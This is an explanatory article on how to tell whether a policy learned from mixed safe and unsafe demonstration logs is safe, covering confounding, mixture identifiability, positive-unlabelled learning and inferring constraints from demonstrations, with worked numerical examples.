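# Identifying safe behaviour from logged data that mixes safe and unsafe demonstrations

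## What does it mean for a log to show that a policy is safe?

Imitation learning trains an artificial agent on records of how others behaved. The agent learns to act much as a driver or a ship's pilot did in each situation, so nobody has to define good behaviour in advance. A log is a fixed collection of these records that the learner cannot add to, and each recorded stretch of behaviour in it is a demonstration. If some demonstrators behaved unsafely and nobody has separated their records from the rest, the agent may learn the unsafe behaviour too.

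People train agents on logs mostly because trial and error would be too damaging. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the example of ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded waterway where no one can let an agent learn by causing collisions, so it has to learn from old traffic records. Such records usually mix safe and unsafe behaviour. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that driving data contain fast, risky manoeuvres as well as cautious ones.

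The same question applies to language models on a larger scale. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a common view of that corpus as a set of demonstrations of human behaviour. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) notes that training on all the available text inevitably includes unsafe human writing, so the model learns to imitate harmful authors along with the rest.

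### Safe actions, safe runs and safe policies

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which is the situation as its inputs describe it, and takes an action. The next state then follows with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A run is the whole sequence from start to finish. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Every step brings a reward, which measures success at the task, and a cost, which measures harm and is never negative. A policy counts as safe, as Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran set out in *SafeMIL* (2025), when its expected total cost stays within a stated budget b:

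E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ b

Here c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and the average is over what would happen if π chose the actions. Their version also discounts later costs and covers several kinds of harm, each with its own budget. The agent must find a policy that passes this test and earns as much reward as possible.

People also call single actions and single runs safe, and those judgements can differ from the judgement on the policy. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, call a run unsafe when its total cost exceeds the budget. A safe policy can produce many unsafe runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

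Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive budget makes no sense for catastrophes, because there is no acceptable number of them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter test that requires a run to stay within budget with probability 1. The average is still the standard test, and it is the one meant here unless otherwise stated.

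Whether an action is safe depends partly on what follows it. Driving fast into a blind bend may do no harm at that moment but leave the driver with no safe action a second later. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) accounts for this by working backwards from the final step. A situation is safe only if it still offers a safe action, and an action is safe only if it does not lead to an unsafe situation.

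A policy trained only on safe runs can still be unsafe. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation. It minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. The cloned policy makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the demonstrators rarely met, where it makes larger ones. As a comparison for their own method, Haroon and Fleming cloned only the runs that stayed within the cost budget. On PointButton2, a simulated robot-navigation task with a budget of 25, the resulting policies had an average cost of about 33. Their method's statistical guarantee covers the share of unsafe runs in the training set. They measure the cost of the policy trained on that set but give no bound for it.

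*Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2023) uses "safe" in another sense, calling a policy safe when it does at least as well as the one now in use. A policy can meet this definition and still do a great deal of harm if the current policy does even more harm.

All of this concerns runs that the target policy, the one whose safety is in question, would produce. The log instead holds runs of the behaviour policy, which is whatever policy or mixture of policies the demonstrators followed. Much of the difficulty comes from this mismatch.

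### What a mixed log may contain

A statistical mixture draws on several sources, called components, in fixed proportions. Mixed logs vary widely in what they record about their components.

The simplest logs record only situations and actions, as most text corpora do. A learner can imitate the behaviour in such a log, but nothing in it marks which behaviour caused harm.

Some logs also record outcomes. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents DSRL, a test collection that includes a reward and a cost at every step, though the policies that produced the runs are unknown. Outside a simulator, someone has to write the cost function before costs can be logged. Seo and colleagues think this can be as hard as designing a reward, because what counts as safe is often subtle, dependent on context and hard to measure.

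Sometimes a person can judge a whole run even when no one can score each step. Haroon and Fleming draw 200 runs at random and, for each one, ask only whether it went over budget. They also ask which of two short clips looks safer. Because the 200 runs are drawn at random, their yes-or-no labels can represent the whole log.

Alternatively, the log may come with a separate set of runs that everyone agrees were unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues combine a small set of unsafe runs with a large unlabelled mixture. They observe that such sets often accumulate without deliberate collection, as with vehicle accidents or toxic replies that chatbot users report. Such a set is not a random sample of the harm, though, because users report only what they notice. Seo and colleagues study a variant with two separate sets, one of safe but possibly clumsy demonstrations and one of skilled but possibly unsafe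 ones, again alongside unlabelled data.

### A junction with something missing

A hypothetical log of 1,000 passes through a road junction records the driver's speed and whether each pass ended in a near miss. Drivers went fast on 600 passes, with 30 near misses, and slow on 400, with 40. Each near miss counts as 1 unit of harm and any other pass as 0, and the junction's operator tolerates up to 6 near misses per 100 passes.

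In the log, 5% of fast passes and 10% of slow ones ended badly. On a naive reading, driving fast is therefore safer, and a policy of always driving fast would meet the budget, while always driving slowly would exceed it.

There is one more fact about this junction. The drivers could see whether a pedestrian was near, and the log does not record it.

Real driving data leave out some of what drivers respond to. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) mentions human drivers who have a wider field of vision than a robot driver's camera. In an example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), the demonstrator reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the learner's data include only positions and speeds. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes unrecorded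 road or weather conditions that affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. A hidden confounder is something missing from the log that influenced both the action and its outcome.

### When more data helps and when it does not

Collecting more passes would make the 5% estimate more precise. With 600 fast passes, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way. With 60,000 it would be about 0.17, and it keeps shrinking as the log grows. This is an estimation problem, in which the data measure the right quantity but there are too few of them.

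Suppose instead that a faulty recorder loses the outcome of one pass in five, and that 5% of the passes with recorded outcomes end in a near miss. The share of all passes that end in a near miss is then 4% if every lost pass went well and 24% if every lost pass ended in a near miss. A log a thousand times as long from the same recorder would let us estimate the 5% and the one in five more precisely, but it would not narrow the range from 4% to 24%.

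That second problem is one of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Here the share of near misses is only partially identified, meaning it is confined to a range. The ends of that range are its bounds, and they are sharp because nobody could narrow them without another assumption or another kind of data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) includes missing outcomes of this sort among its examples. It distinguishes inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification, which concerns what can be learned from them.

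The distinction is old in economics. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term "identification" to a 1949 article by Koopmans, who proposed imagining that the full distribution of the data is known and then asking what would still be in doubt. Manski argues that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and that only a stronger assumption or a different kind of data will ease it. With the faulty recorder, we could assume that lost passes resemble the recorded ones, which gives 5%, or we could collect data with a working recorder.

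A margin of error covers only estimation error, so a very long log can make the margin tiny even when the estimate is of the wrong quantity.

### Observing and intervening

The junction log records every outcome, but it still has an identification problem. The 5% describes passes in which the driver chose to go fast. The safety of an always-fast policy depends on what happens when the policy sets the speed to fast regardless of what the driver would have chosen. In causal notation, this is written do(fast), where do(x) means setting an action to x from outside.

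*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose records make the worse of two treatments look better. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else, but the records leave out age. Only younger patients can recover, and A works better for them. For one value of the example's free parameter, giving everyone A would cure 40% of patients, while giving everyone B would cure 20%. In the log, however, 25% of patients on B recovered and none on A did, because A went only to patients whom neither drug could help.

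The general formulas, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, state for expected rewards, differ in a single term. For the probability of harm in a given situation, with u standing for the unrecorded factor, they become:

P(harm | a) = Σᵤ P(harm | a, u) × P(u | a)

P(harm | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(harm | a, u) × P(u)

The first line weights each value of u by how common it was when demonstrators chose a, while the second weights it by how common it is overall. If demonstrators reacted to u, and u affects harm, the two lines will generally give different values.

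In the junction example, u is the pedestrian. The invented figures below show one way the missing column might look, and they add up to the totals in the log.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near (400 passes) | 25 near misses in 100 passes (25%) | 39 in 300 (13%) |
| No pedestrian near (600 passes) | 5 in 500 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| What the log records | 30 in 600 (5%) | 40 in 400 (10%) |

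In this world, slowing down nearly halves the risk of a near miss when a pedestrian is nearby and makes no difference otherwise. Drivers slowed for pedestrians, so three quarters of the slow passes had a pedestrian nearby, compared with one sixth of the fast ones, which makes slow passes look more dangerous in the log. The near-miss rate would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 1% = 10.6% if every car went fast and 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 1% = 5.8% if every car went slowly. Of these two policies, only driving slowly stays within the budget of 6 in 100.

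But the naive reading might also be right. Perhaps the drivers paid no attention to pedestrians, and slow cars get into more trouble because they prompt the drivers behind to overtake. Then 5% and 10% are the true rates, and the verdicts on the two speeds are reversed. Both explanations would produce the same log, however long it was. This is non-identifiability, which Joshi and colleagues define as the existence of two models that match on all the available data but differ on what a policy would achieve. The log still limits how bad each speed can be, though working out how tight those limits are takes more argument.

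### Four obstacles

The pedestrian is an example of unrecorded information, and three other things can stop a mixed log from settling whether a policy is safe.

One problem is that the 1,000 passes may come from both careful and reckless drivers, with no record of who made each pass. Seo and colleagues warn that pooling demonstrations from people with different priorities leaves the learner to separate safety from skill.

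Even if someone picked out the careful drivers, the log might not show which rule they followed. They might slow down for pedestrians or for darkness, and if pedestrians crossed only after dark, both rules would fit every pass. A policy that learned to slow down only for darkness would then fail to slow down for a pedestrian crossing at noon. Seo and colleagues call recovering a cost function from demonstrations ill-posed because more than one cost function fits the same behaviour.

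The last obstacle is missing cases. Liao and colleagues call this limited coverage and list it separately from confounding. The log may contain few or none of the situations and actions that the target policy would produce, so both kinds of ignorance can occur. If drivers seldom go fast past a pedestrian, a longer log will eventually contain enough fast passes to learn from, but if they never do, extending the log won't help.

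## Can safe demonstrators be told apart from unsafe ones without labels?

If a learner could tell which of the unnamed drivers in the junction log are careful, it would copy only those drivers. Whether the careful drivers can be identified depends mostly on how many of each driver's actions the log links to the same driver.

### One action per demonstrator

If half of all logged actions are risky, every demonstrator may take risks half the time, or half the demonstrators may always take risks while the others never do. If each demonstrator contributes only one action, both populations produce the same log, and more records would not distinguish them. The difference matters to a learner because only the second population contains anyone safe to copy. The junction log has this problem because it holds one speed per pass and no names.

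Suppose each run contains two actions by the same demonstrator, chosen independently of each other. If everyone takes risks half the time, both actions are risky in 25% of runs. If half the demonstrators always take risks and the other half never do, both are risky in 50% of runs. With enough runs, we can tell these two cases apart by counting how often both actions are risky.

Two actions are enough here because the two populations are so different, but some pairs of populations need three. Suppose that in one population, half the demonstrators take risks on 30% of their actions and half on 70%. In the other, a reckless fifth take risks on 90% of their actions and everyone else on 40%. In both populations, half of all actions are risky, and both actions are risky in 29% of two-action runs, so no number of two-action runs is enough to tell whether there is a reckless minority. With a third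 action, the populations differ slightly. All three actions are risky in 18.5% of runs in the evenly split population and in 19.7% in the one with the reckless fifth.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that 2m − 1 actions per run are always enough to identify m types of demonstrator and their shares, if we consider only explanations with at most m types. For every m, 2m − 2 actions are too few for some populations. So two types need three actions in general, and ten types need 19.

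Fewer observations are needed when the types of demonstrator have special structure. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) gives two such cases. Three observations are enough when the types are linearly independent, meaning that no type's behaviour is a weighted combination of the others'. Two are enough under a stronger condition called joint irreducibility, which holds when one type always takes risks and the other never does. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) covered the cases in between in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*. If every set of k types out of m is linearly independent, (2m − 1)/(k − 1) observations are enough, so ten types need only five actions per run when every set of five is independent.

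Knowing which types of demonstrator exist does not reveal which type produced a given run. In the earlier example, where the two types take risks at rates of 30% and 70%, someone who knew both rates exactly and assigned each three-action run to the likelier type would still get 21.6% of runs wrong. The error falls to 7.8% with 11 actions per run and 2.6% with 21. Adding more runs of the same length does not reduce it. The recovered rates are enough for a learner to copy the cautious type, but deleting the reckless runs requires long runs.

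### Long runs by one demonstrator

A driver's actions are not independent, because each one changes the situation she faces next. The usual model of a run is therefore a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the demonstrator stays the same throughout a long run, the run may contain enough statistical evidence to identify the demonstrator's type.

*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives two conditions under which the components of a mixture can be told apart without labels. The first is mixing, which requires each component to settle into stable long-run frequencies. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. The second is separation, which requires that for any two components there is some situation and action that both produce with frequency at least α, and after which their probabilities for the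 next situation differ by at least Δ.

Their procedure cuts each run into four segments and uses only the second and fourth. The gap between them makes them nearly independent, so chance errors in one do not repeat in the other. From each segment, the procedure estimates what tends to follow each situation and action. It then pools these estimates over all runs to find the few directions along which the components differ, and discards the rest as noise. Next it measures the distance between every pair of runs along those directions and forms clusters by linking pairs closer than a threshold. Finally it estimates a model for each cluster and uses these models to assign the held-back runs to clusters.

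With K components, S situations and mixing time t, this method recovers every label correctly with high probability from about K²S runs of length K^(3/2) × t, ignoring logarithmic factors and large constants that depend on α and Δ. Halving Δ multiplies the run length in the guarantee by about 64 and the number of runs by about 256, though Kausik and colleagues describe this dependence as conservative. They tested the method on 1,000 runs in an eight-by-eight grid with a mixing time of about 25 steps. It labelled 96.6% of runs correctly, compared with 73.2% for a standard fitting method started from random guesses. The clustering error dropped sharply once runs reached 60 to 70 steps, close to three mixing times.

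The two components in that experiment were different environments with the same behaviour policy, whereas demonstrators at a junction share one environment and differ in their policies. The theory also covers these demonstrators if each pair of situation and action counts as a single state of a Markov chain. The pair (s′, a′) follows (s, a) with probability P(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s′), so two policies that act differently in s′ give chains with different transitions. The 96.6% is little evidence of how well the method would separate drivers, whose policies may differ far less than the experiment's two grids, one normal and one rigged against the agent.

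Demonstrators can also differ both in what they want and in how randomly they choose. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) gives every run a reward to represent the first and a temperature to measure the second. A driver who passes close to pedestrians may not mind the risk, or may want to avoid it but steer badly. A method that assumes everyone chooses equally randomly can mistake bad steering for a different aim.

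They proved that the distribution of sufficiently long runs determines the rewards, the temperatures, the share of each reward-temperature combination and the number of classes. The proof assumes that the learner knows how the environment works, that every situation is reachable from every other, and that neither reward nor temperature changes during a run. It also fixes a scale and a zero point for rewards, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour. For K rewards, H temperatures and S situations, runs of 2KHS − 1 steps are long enough. On the 80-cell grid in their simulations, with two rewards and two temperatures, this is 639 steps.

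Shorter runs may be enough to tell demonstrators apart, but runs of ten actions were not. Enlarging the training set from 50 of these runs to 300 improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the classification of individual runs. As in the example with rates of 30% and 70%, more runs improve estimates about the population, but learning more about one demonstrator requires longer runs.

### Short runs, changing demonstrators and rare situations

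Short runs are common, such as a social media post by an anonymous author or a single pass through a junction. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) reports that methods built on three-step runs needed 100 million such runs to bring classification error below 10%. Accuracy improves exponentially as runs get longer.

Related work suggests how many steps are enough when a learner acts in an environment drawn at random from L possibilities without knowing which one it is in. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) showed that about log(L/ε)/δ² steps identify the environment with error at most ε, if the environments' next-step probabilities differ by at least δ everywhere. For two environments, a difference of 0.1 and an error of 1%, this is around 500 steps, up to a constant factor. Without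 any separation, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of hidden environments, as *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) showed. A learner with a fixed log is at a disadvantage compared with the learners in these two papers, because it cannot choose actions that would expose the difference.

All of these methods also assume that the same demonstrator acts throughout each run. Suppose half the drivers always take risks and half never do, but a new driver is chosen at random before each action. Both actions in a two-action run are then risky 25% of the time, just as they would be if every driver took risks half the time. The two cases produce the same pattern of actions in runs of any length, so neither more runs nor longer ones can distinguish them. If drivers change less often, the data contain some evidence of the two types, but a method that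 assumes one driver per run will give wrong results. A driver who is careful until she is late for work fits neither type. Zhu, Fang and Zheng leave preferences that change within a run to future work.

Rare situations are the most difficult case for safety, because careful and reckless people often differ there. In *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on how well any reasonably stable method can cluster runs. The limit depends on run length multiplied by D, a measure of how much two components differ. D is the sum, over all situations, of how differently the two components behave in each one, weighted by how often it occurs. A situation that almost never occurs therefore adds almost nothing to D, however differently people behave in it. Perfect clustering also requires run length times D to grow at least as fast as the logarithm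 of the number of runs, so collecting more runs makes perfect clustering slightly harder.

They also point out that the guarantee of Kausik and colleagues is attractive only when every pair of components differs in some frequently visited state. If visits are spread evenly over S states, the required run length grows as S³. Their own algorithm reduces this to S² and does not need α or Δ in advance, but it is still subject to the same limit.

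Suppose a log records pedestrians, one appears at each step with probability 1 in 1,000, and two types of driver behave identically until one does. About 90% of 100-step runs then contain no pedestrian, so they give no evidence of which type was driving, and this proportion stays the same in a larger log. But about 15 runs in every 100,000 contain three or more pedestrians. With a log large enough to include many such runs, a learner could work out how each type behaves near pedestrians and how common each type is, even though it still couldn't classify most individual runs.

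A company could not clean such a log by deleting all the reckless drivers' runs. It could delete the runs in which someone visibly failed to brake, but the reckless drivers' other runs would remain, and those are harmless to imitate only because nothing happened in them.

### Which cluster is the safe one?

Even a method that sorts every run perfectly into two clusters cannot determine which cluster is safe. Every identification result above holds only up to relabelling, because swapping the names of the components leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Lee and colleagues account for this in their definition of error, which counts mistakes under whichever matching of names gives the fewest.

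*TRAIL-IRL* divided 140 seasonal tracks from 79 white storks into four reward classes and three temperature levels. Zhu and his co-authors could describe one class as heading south-west and another as staying in the north because direction is visible on a map. Harm is often not visible in a list of situations and actions, so someone has to supply a cost signal, a judgement or an example from outside the data to tell which class is unsafe.

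Calling the larger cluster safe assumes that most demonstrators behave safely. On a road where most drivers speed, this method would label speeding as safe.

Telling safe demonstrators from unsafe ones can require little outside information. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, found the same pattern in a related problem, where the log records who acted but not which actions they took. Differences among demonstrators let a learner recover the hidden actions and everyone's policies up to a relabelling of the actions, and a small amount of labelled data then settles the labels. Similarly, if drivers fall into two clusters and we know that exactly one is safe, one correct label would be enough to identify it.

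The clusters may not separate safe demonstrators from unsafe ones, though. Clustering divides runs by whatever differs most, which might be lane choice, vehicle type or how steadily the driver steers. Both clusters may be unsafe, or each may contain some of the reckless drivers. One labelled run is then weak evidence about the rest of its cluster, especially since a safe policy can occasionally produce an unsafe run. Labelling a random sample of runs from each cluster is more informative. If 30 randomly chosen runs from a cluster all turn out to be safe, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of its runs are unsafe. Labelling more runs tightens this estimate.

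### A log with a known unsafe sample

Randomly sampled labels are not always available. More often there are accident reports or complaints, which give examples of unsafe behaviour but no confirmed examples of safe behaviour. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data, where "positive" means the kind for which examples exist, in this case the unsafe records.

Let U be the distribution of behaviour in the unsafe sample, F the distribution in the mixed log, and R the distribution for everyone else. If the unsafe share of the log is κ, then

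F = κU + (1 − κ)R

The learner can estimate F and U from data, and must find κ and R. Finding κ is called mixture proportion estimation. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) showed that κ is not identifiable even with unlimited data from both sources, because one can always move some of the unsafe behaviour from the first term into the second.

Suppose there are three possible actions. Unsafe demonstrators choose them with probabilities U = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the actions' frequencies in the mixed log are F = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If κ is the unsafe share of the log, the safe demonstrators' probabilities are R = (F − κU)/(1 − κ). The only constraint is that no probability in R can be negative, so κ can be at most the smallest ratio of F to U. The ratios are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 and 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the unsafe share can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

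| Unsafe share κ | Others choose action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.533 |

Each row reproduces the mixed log exactly. If action 1 is the dangerous one, the remaining demonstrators may never take it or may take it one time in five, and more data of this kind will not narrow that range.

Blanchard and his co-authors made the answer unique by requiring that R is not a mixture containing U, a condition later work calls irreducibility. In the example, this forces κ to be 0.4. When the set of actions is finite, the condition means that unsafe demonstrators sometimes do something that the others never do. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, ranks irreducibility as the weakest of the standard assumptions. The strongest is that the two groups' behaviour does not overlap.

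Even irreducibility, the weakest of these conditions, is doubtful for drivers, because careful people occasionally do almost everything that reckless people do, only less often. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes several applications where irreducibility fails, such as estimating how common a health condition is when people under-report it everywhere. Methods that assume irreducibility then return the largest possible κ, which overestimates the true one.

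Overestimating the unsafe share is a safety problem because it attributes too much of the dangerous behaviour to the known unsafe group, which makes the other demonstrators look safer than they are. In the example, the method would attribute every instance of action 1 to unsafe demonstrators and estimate that the others never take it.

Irreducibility makes the unsafe share identifiable, but the share can still be hard to estimate. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that, in the worst case, any estimator of it converges arbitrarily slowly. Blanchard and colleagues constructed an upper confidence limit that, applied here, bounds the unsafe share whatever the distributions are. They also proved that no useful lower limit is equally general when records can vary continuously. An analyst might therefore be able to establish that at most 40% of a log came from the known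 unsafe kind of demonstrator, but not that any of it did.

A learner can sort records without knowing the share κ. Dividing the mixture equation by U gives F/U = κ + (1 − κ)R/U, so as long as κ is below 1, a record with a higher F/U also has a higher R/U. The learner can therefore estimate F/U and use it to rank records in the same order as R/U would. Blanchard and his co-authors used this to show that the best filter for a given tolerance of unsafe records can be learned when κ is unknown.

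In the example, action 3 has the highest ratio. Keeping only records of action 3 would retain 20% of the unsafe group's behaviour, and the unsafe share of the kept records would be at most 0.2, half the original maximum. For records of action 1, the unsafe share could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The filter is the best available, but the learner still does not know the actual unsafe share of the records it keeps.

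All this assumes that the unsafe sample is representative of unsafe behaviour in the log. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, observe that most earlier work assumes this, or that the share of positives (here, unsafe demonstrations) is known, or both. Their own bounds on the amount of data required do not assume that the share is known. Accident reports and user complaints are rarely representative. Suppose that reports over-represent action 1 and that unsafe demonstrators actually choose the three actions with probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The largest possible unsafe share is then two thirds, not the calculated 0.4.

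A few labels can narrow the range to a single value. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues proved that κ is identified if we know what fraction of even one kind of record came from the positive group. If investigators traced a random sample of the action 1 records and found that half came from unsafe demonstrators, the unsafe share would be 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2, and the other demonstrators would take action 1 with probability 0.125.

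Longer runs also help here. Suppose the true share is 0.2, each demonstrator keeps to one type, and actions within a run are independent. The others take action 1 a quarter as often as the unsafe group, so they produce two in a row a sixteenth as often and three in a row a sixty-fourth as often. The largest unsafe share that fits the data falls from 0.4 with single actions to 0.25 with pairs and about 0.21 with triples. A share of zero remains possible. With single actions, it could mean that everyone takes action 1 a fifth of the time, but with three or more actions per run, an explanation with only two types can reach zero only by counting as "others" the fifth of demonstrators who behave exactly like the known unsafe ones.

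## Can the safety rule behind the demonstrations be recovered?

Even with every unsafe run removed, a log would contain only what careful people did in the situations they met. The rule they followed would be more useful, because a learner could apply it to new situations. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to work out that rule from behaviour. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a cost and a budget and looks for the best policy, while the inverse problem starts with demonstrations and looks for a cost and a budget that would make the demonstrators' behaviour the best available. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard version, which assumes that the reward is already known.

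The evidence for a safety rule comes from the better options that demonstrators passed up. If a driver in a hurry takes the long way home, something probably ruled out the short way.

### A cell that nobody enters

Suppose people walk from Start to Goal in this grid, moving up, down, left or right, and want to make as few moves as possible.

| Start | T | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| L | C | R |
| X | Y | Z |

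Everyone in the log walks through L, C and R, which takes four moves. Nobody enters T, X, Y or Z. If people always take the shortest permitted route, T must be forbidden, because walking through it would take only two moves. Any route through the bottom row takes at least six, so they would avoid that row whether or not it was forbidden. The rule may therefore forbid any combination of X, Y and Z in addition to T, which makes eight possible rules. Under this assumption, all eight produce the same log, however many people walk.

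A cost function is feasible if the demonstrators' policy would be optimal under it. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) aim to recover all feasible cost functions, because demonstrations rarely identify a single one. Their definition keeps only the cost functions that penalise as few actions as possible, so in the grid it would keep the rule that forbids only T.

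Even then, the size of the cost is unknown. With a budget of zero, a cost of 1 for entering T explains the detour as well as a cost of 1,000, so the log does not show whether T contains wet paint or a live cable. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that with a positive budget, multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint.

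### Choosing the smallest rule

Real demonstrators don't always take the best route, so most methods use a probability model. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model, in which better runs are exponentially more likely. For a set C of forbidden cells,

P(run | C) = exp(β × R(run)) / Z(C) if the run obeys C, and 0 otherwise.

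R is the total reward of the run, and β measures how reliably demonstrators choose high rewards. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × R) over every run that C allows. This formula is exact only when actions have predictable results.

Forbidding something that nobody did leaves the numerator unchanged and either shrinks Z(C) or leaves it the same, so it never makes the log less likely. Scobee and Sastry point out that, without further restrictions, the most likely rule forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. To avoid this, they forbid one state, action or feature at a time, starting with the one that most increases the log's likelihood, and stop when the improvement falls below a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that penalises larger rules directly.

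In the grid, let each move cost 1 and suppose that walkers never return to a cell. The model then gives these probabilities of the route through L, C and R:

| Forbidden cells | Careless walkers (β = 1) | Efficient walkers (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.2% |
| T | 71% | 99.3% |
| T and Y | 100% | 100% |
| T, X, Y and Z | 100% | 100% |

In their main experiments, Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for the gain in average log-likelihood per run. Adding Y to the rule gains 0.34 if β is 1 but only 0.007 if β is 3. An analyst using the same log would therefore conclude that Y is forbidden if she assumes careless walkers (β = 1) and allowed if she assumes efficient ones (β = 3).

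A wrong model of the demonstrator can thus make an analyst confident in the wrong rule. If the bottom row is open and the walkers are efficient, there is an 86% chance that 20 walkers all avoid it. An analyst who believed they were careless would calculate that chance as 0.1% and conclude that something was blocking the row. A larger log would correct this mistake, because about 7 in 1,000 efficient walkers would use the row. It would not help if the walkers never took a longer route than necessary.

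X and Z are a harder case. Once the rule forbids Y, no walker can reach Goal through X or Z without turning back, so forbidding them too doesn't change the likelihood for any β. The method leaves them out of the rule because it prefers small rules by convention, but the log contains no evidence that either cell is safe. Methods that calculate a probability for each possible rule have the same difficulty. An analyst who is certain that Y is forbidden and initially gives X a 30% chance of being forbidden, independently of the other cells, will still give it 30% after any number of walks.

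Scobee and Sastry's results include both missed and false prohibitions. On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, their method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that demonstrators would rarely make on the way to a goal on the right. A lower threshold or fewer demonstrations led to more false prohibitions. In recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others.

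### What optimal demonstrations can prove

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) looks for cells that every possible rule must forbid, rather than for the likeliest rule. It assumes that all the demonstrations are safe and close to optimal, and that the learner knows how the system moves and what quantity the demonstrators were trying to minimise. Any route that respects the known limits and achieves a lower value of that quantity than the demonstrated route must then break the unknown rule. If that route contains only one cell that no demonstrator visited, that cell must be unsafe. T is such a cell. If it contains two, at least one of them is unsafe, but it may be unclear which.

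The method tests a cell by treating it as safe and checking whether any rule still fits the data. If none does, the cell is provably unsafe. Cells that demonstrators visited are assumed safe, and the rest remain undecided.

Chou and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Four safe demonstrations left 256 possible unsafe regions, and reasoning about more efficient routes reduced these to 3. No further task could separate those three, because every more efficient route through one of the two uncertain cells would also pass through the other. They also showed that only the outer layer of an unsafe region, at most one step thick, can be proved unsafe from demonstrations. Any route to the interior has to cross that layer first, so the interior could be safe.

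These proofs depend on how close to optimal the demonstrators were. If walkers in the first grid might take up to twice as many moves as necessary, they could take the four-move route even when the two-move route is permitted, so T is no longer provably unsafe. For human driving in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the driver's own. They assigned a probability of being unsafe to routes between 90% and 100%. The recovered region was less accurate than in their other experiments.

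Newer methods drop some of these assumptions but still rely on good demonstrators. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the demonstrations to learn how the system moves. It then generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats it as evidence of what the rule forbids, so nobody has to collect unsafe runs. But if a demonstrator missed a better option through lack of skill, the method could mistake that option for a forbidden one.

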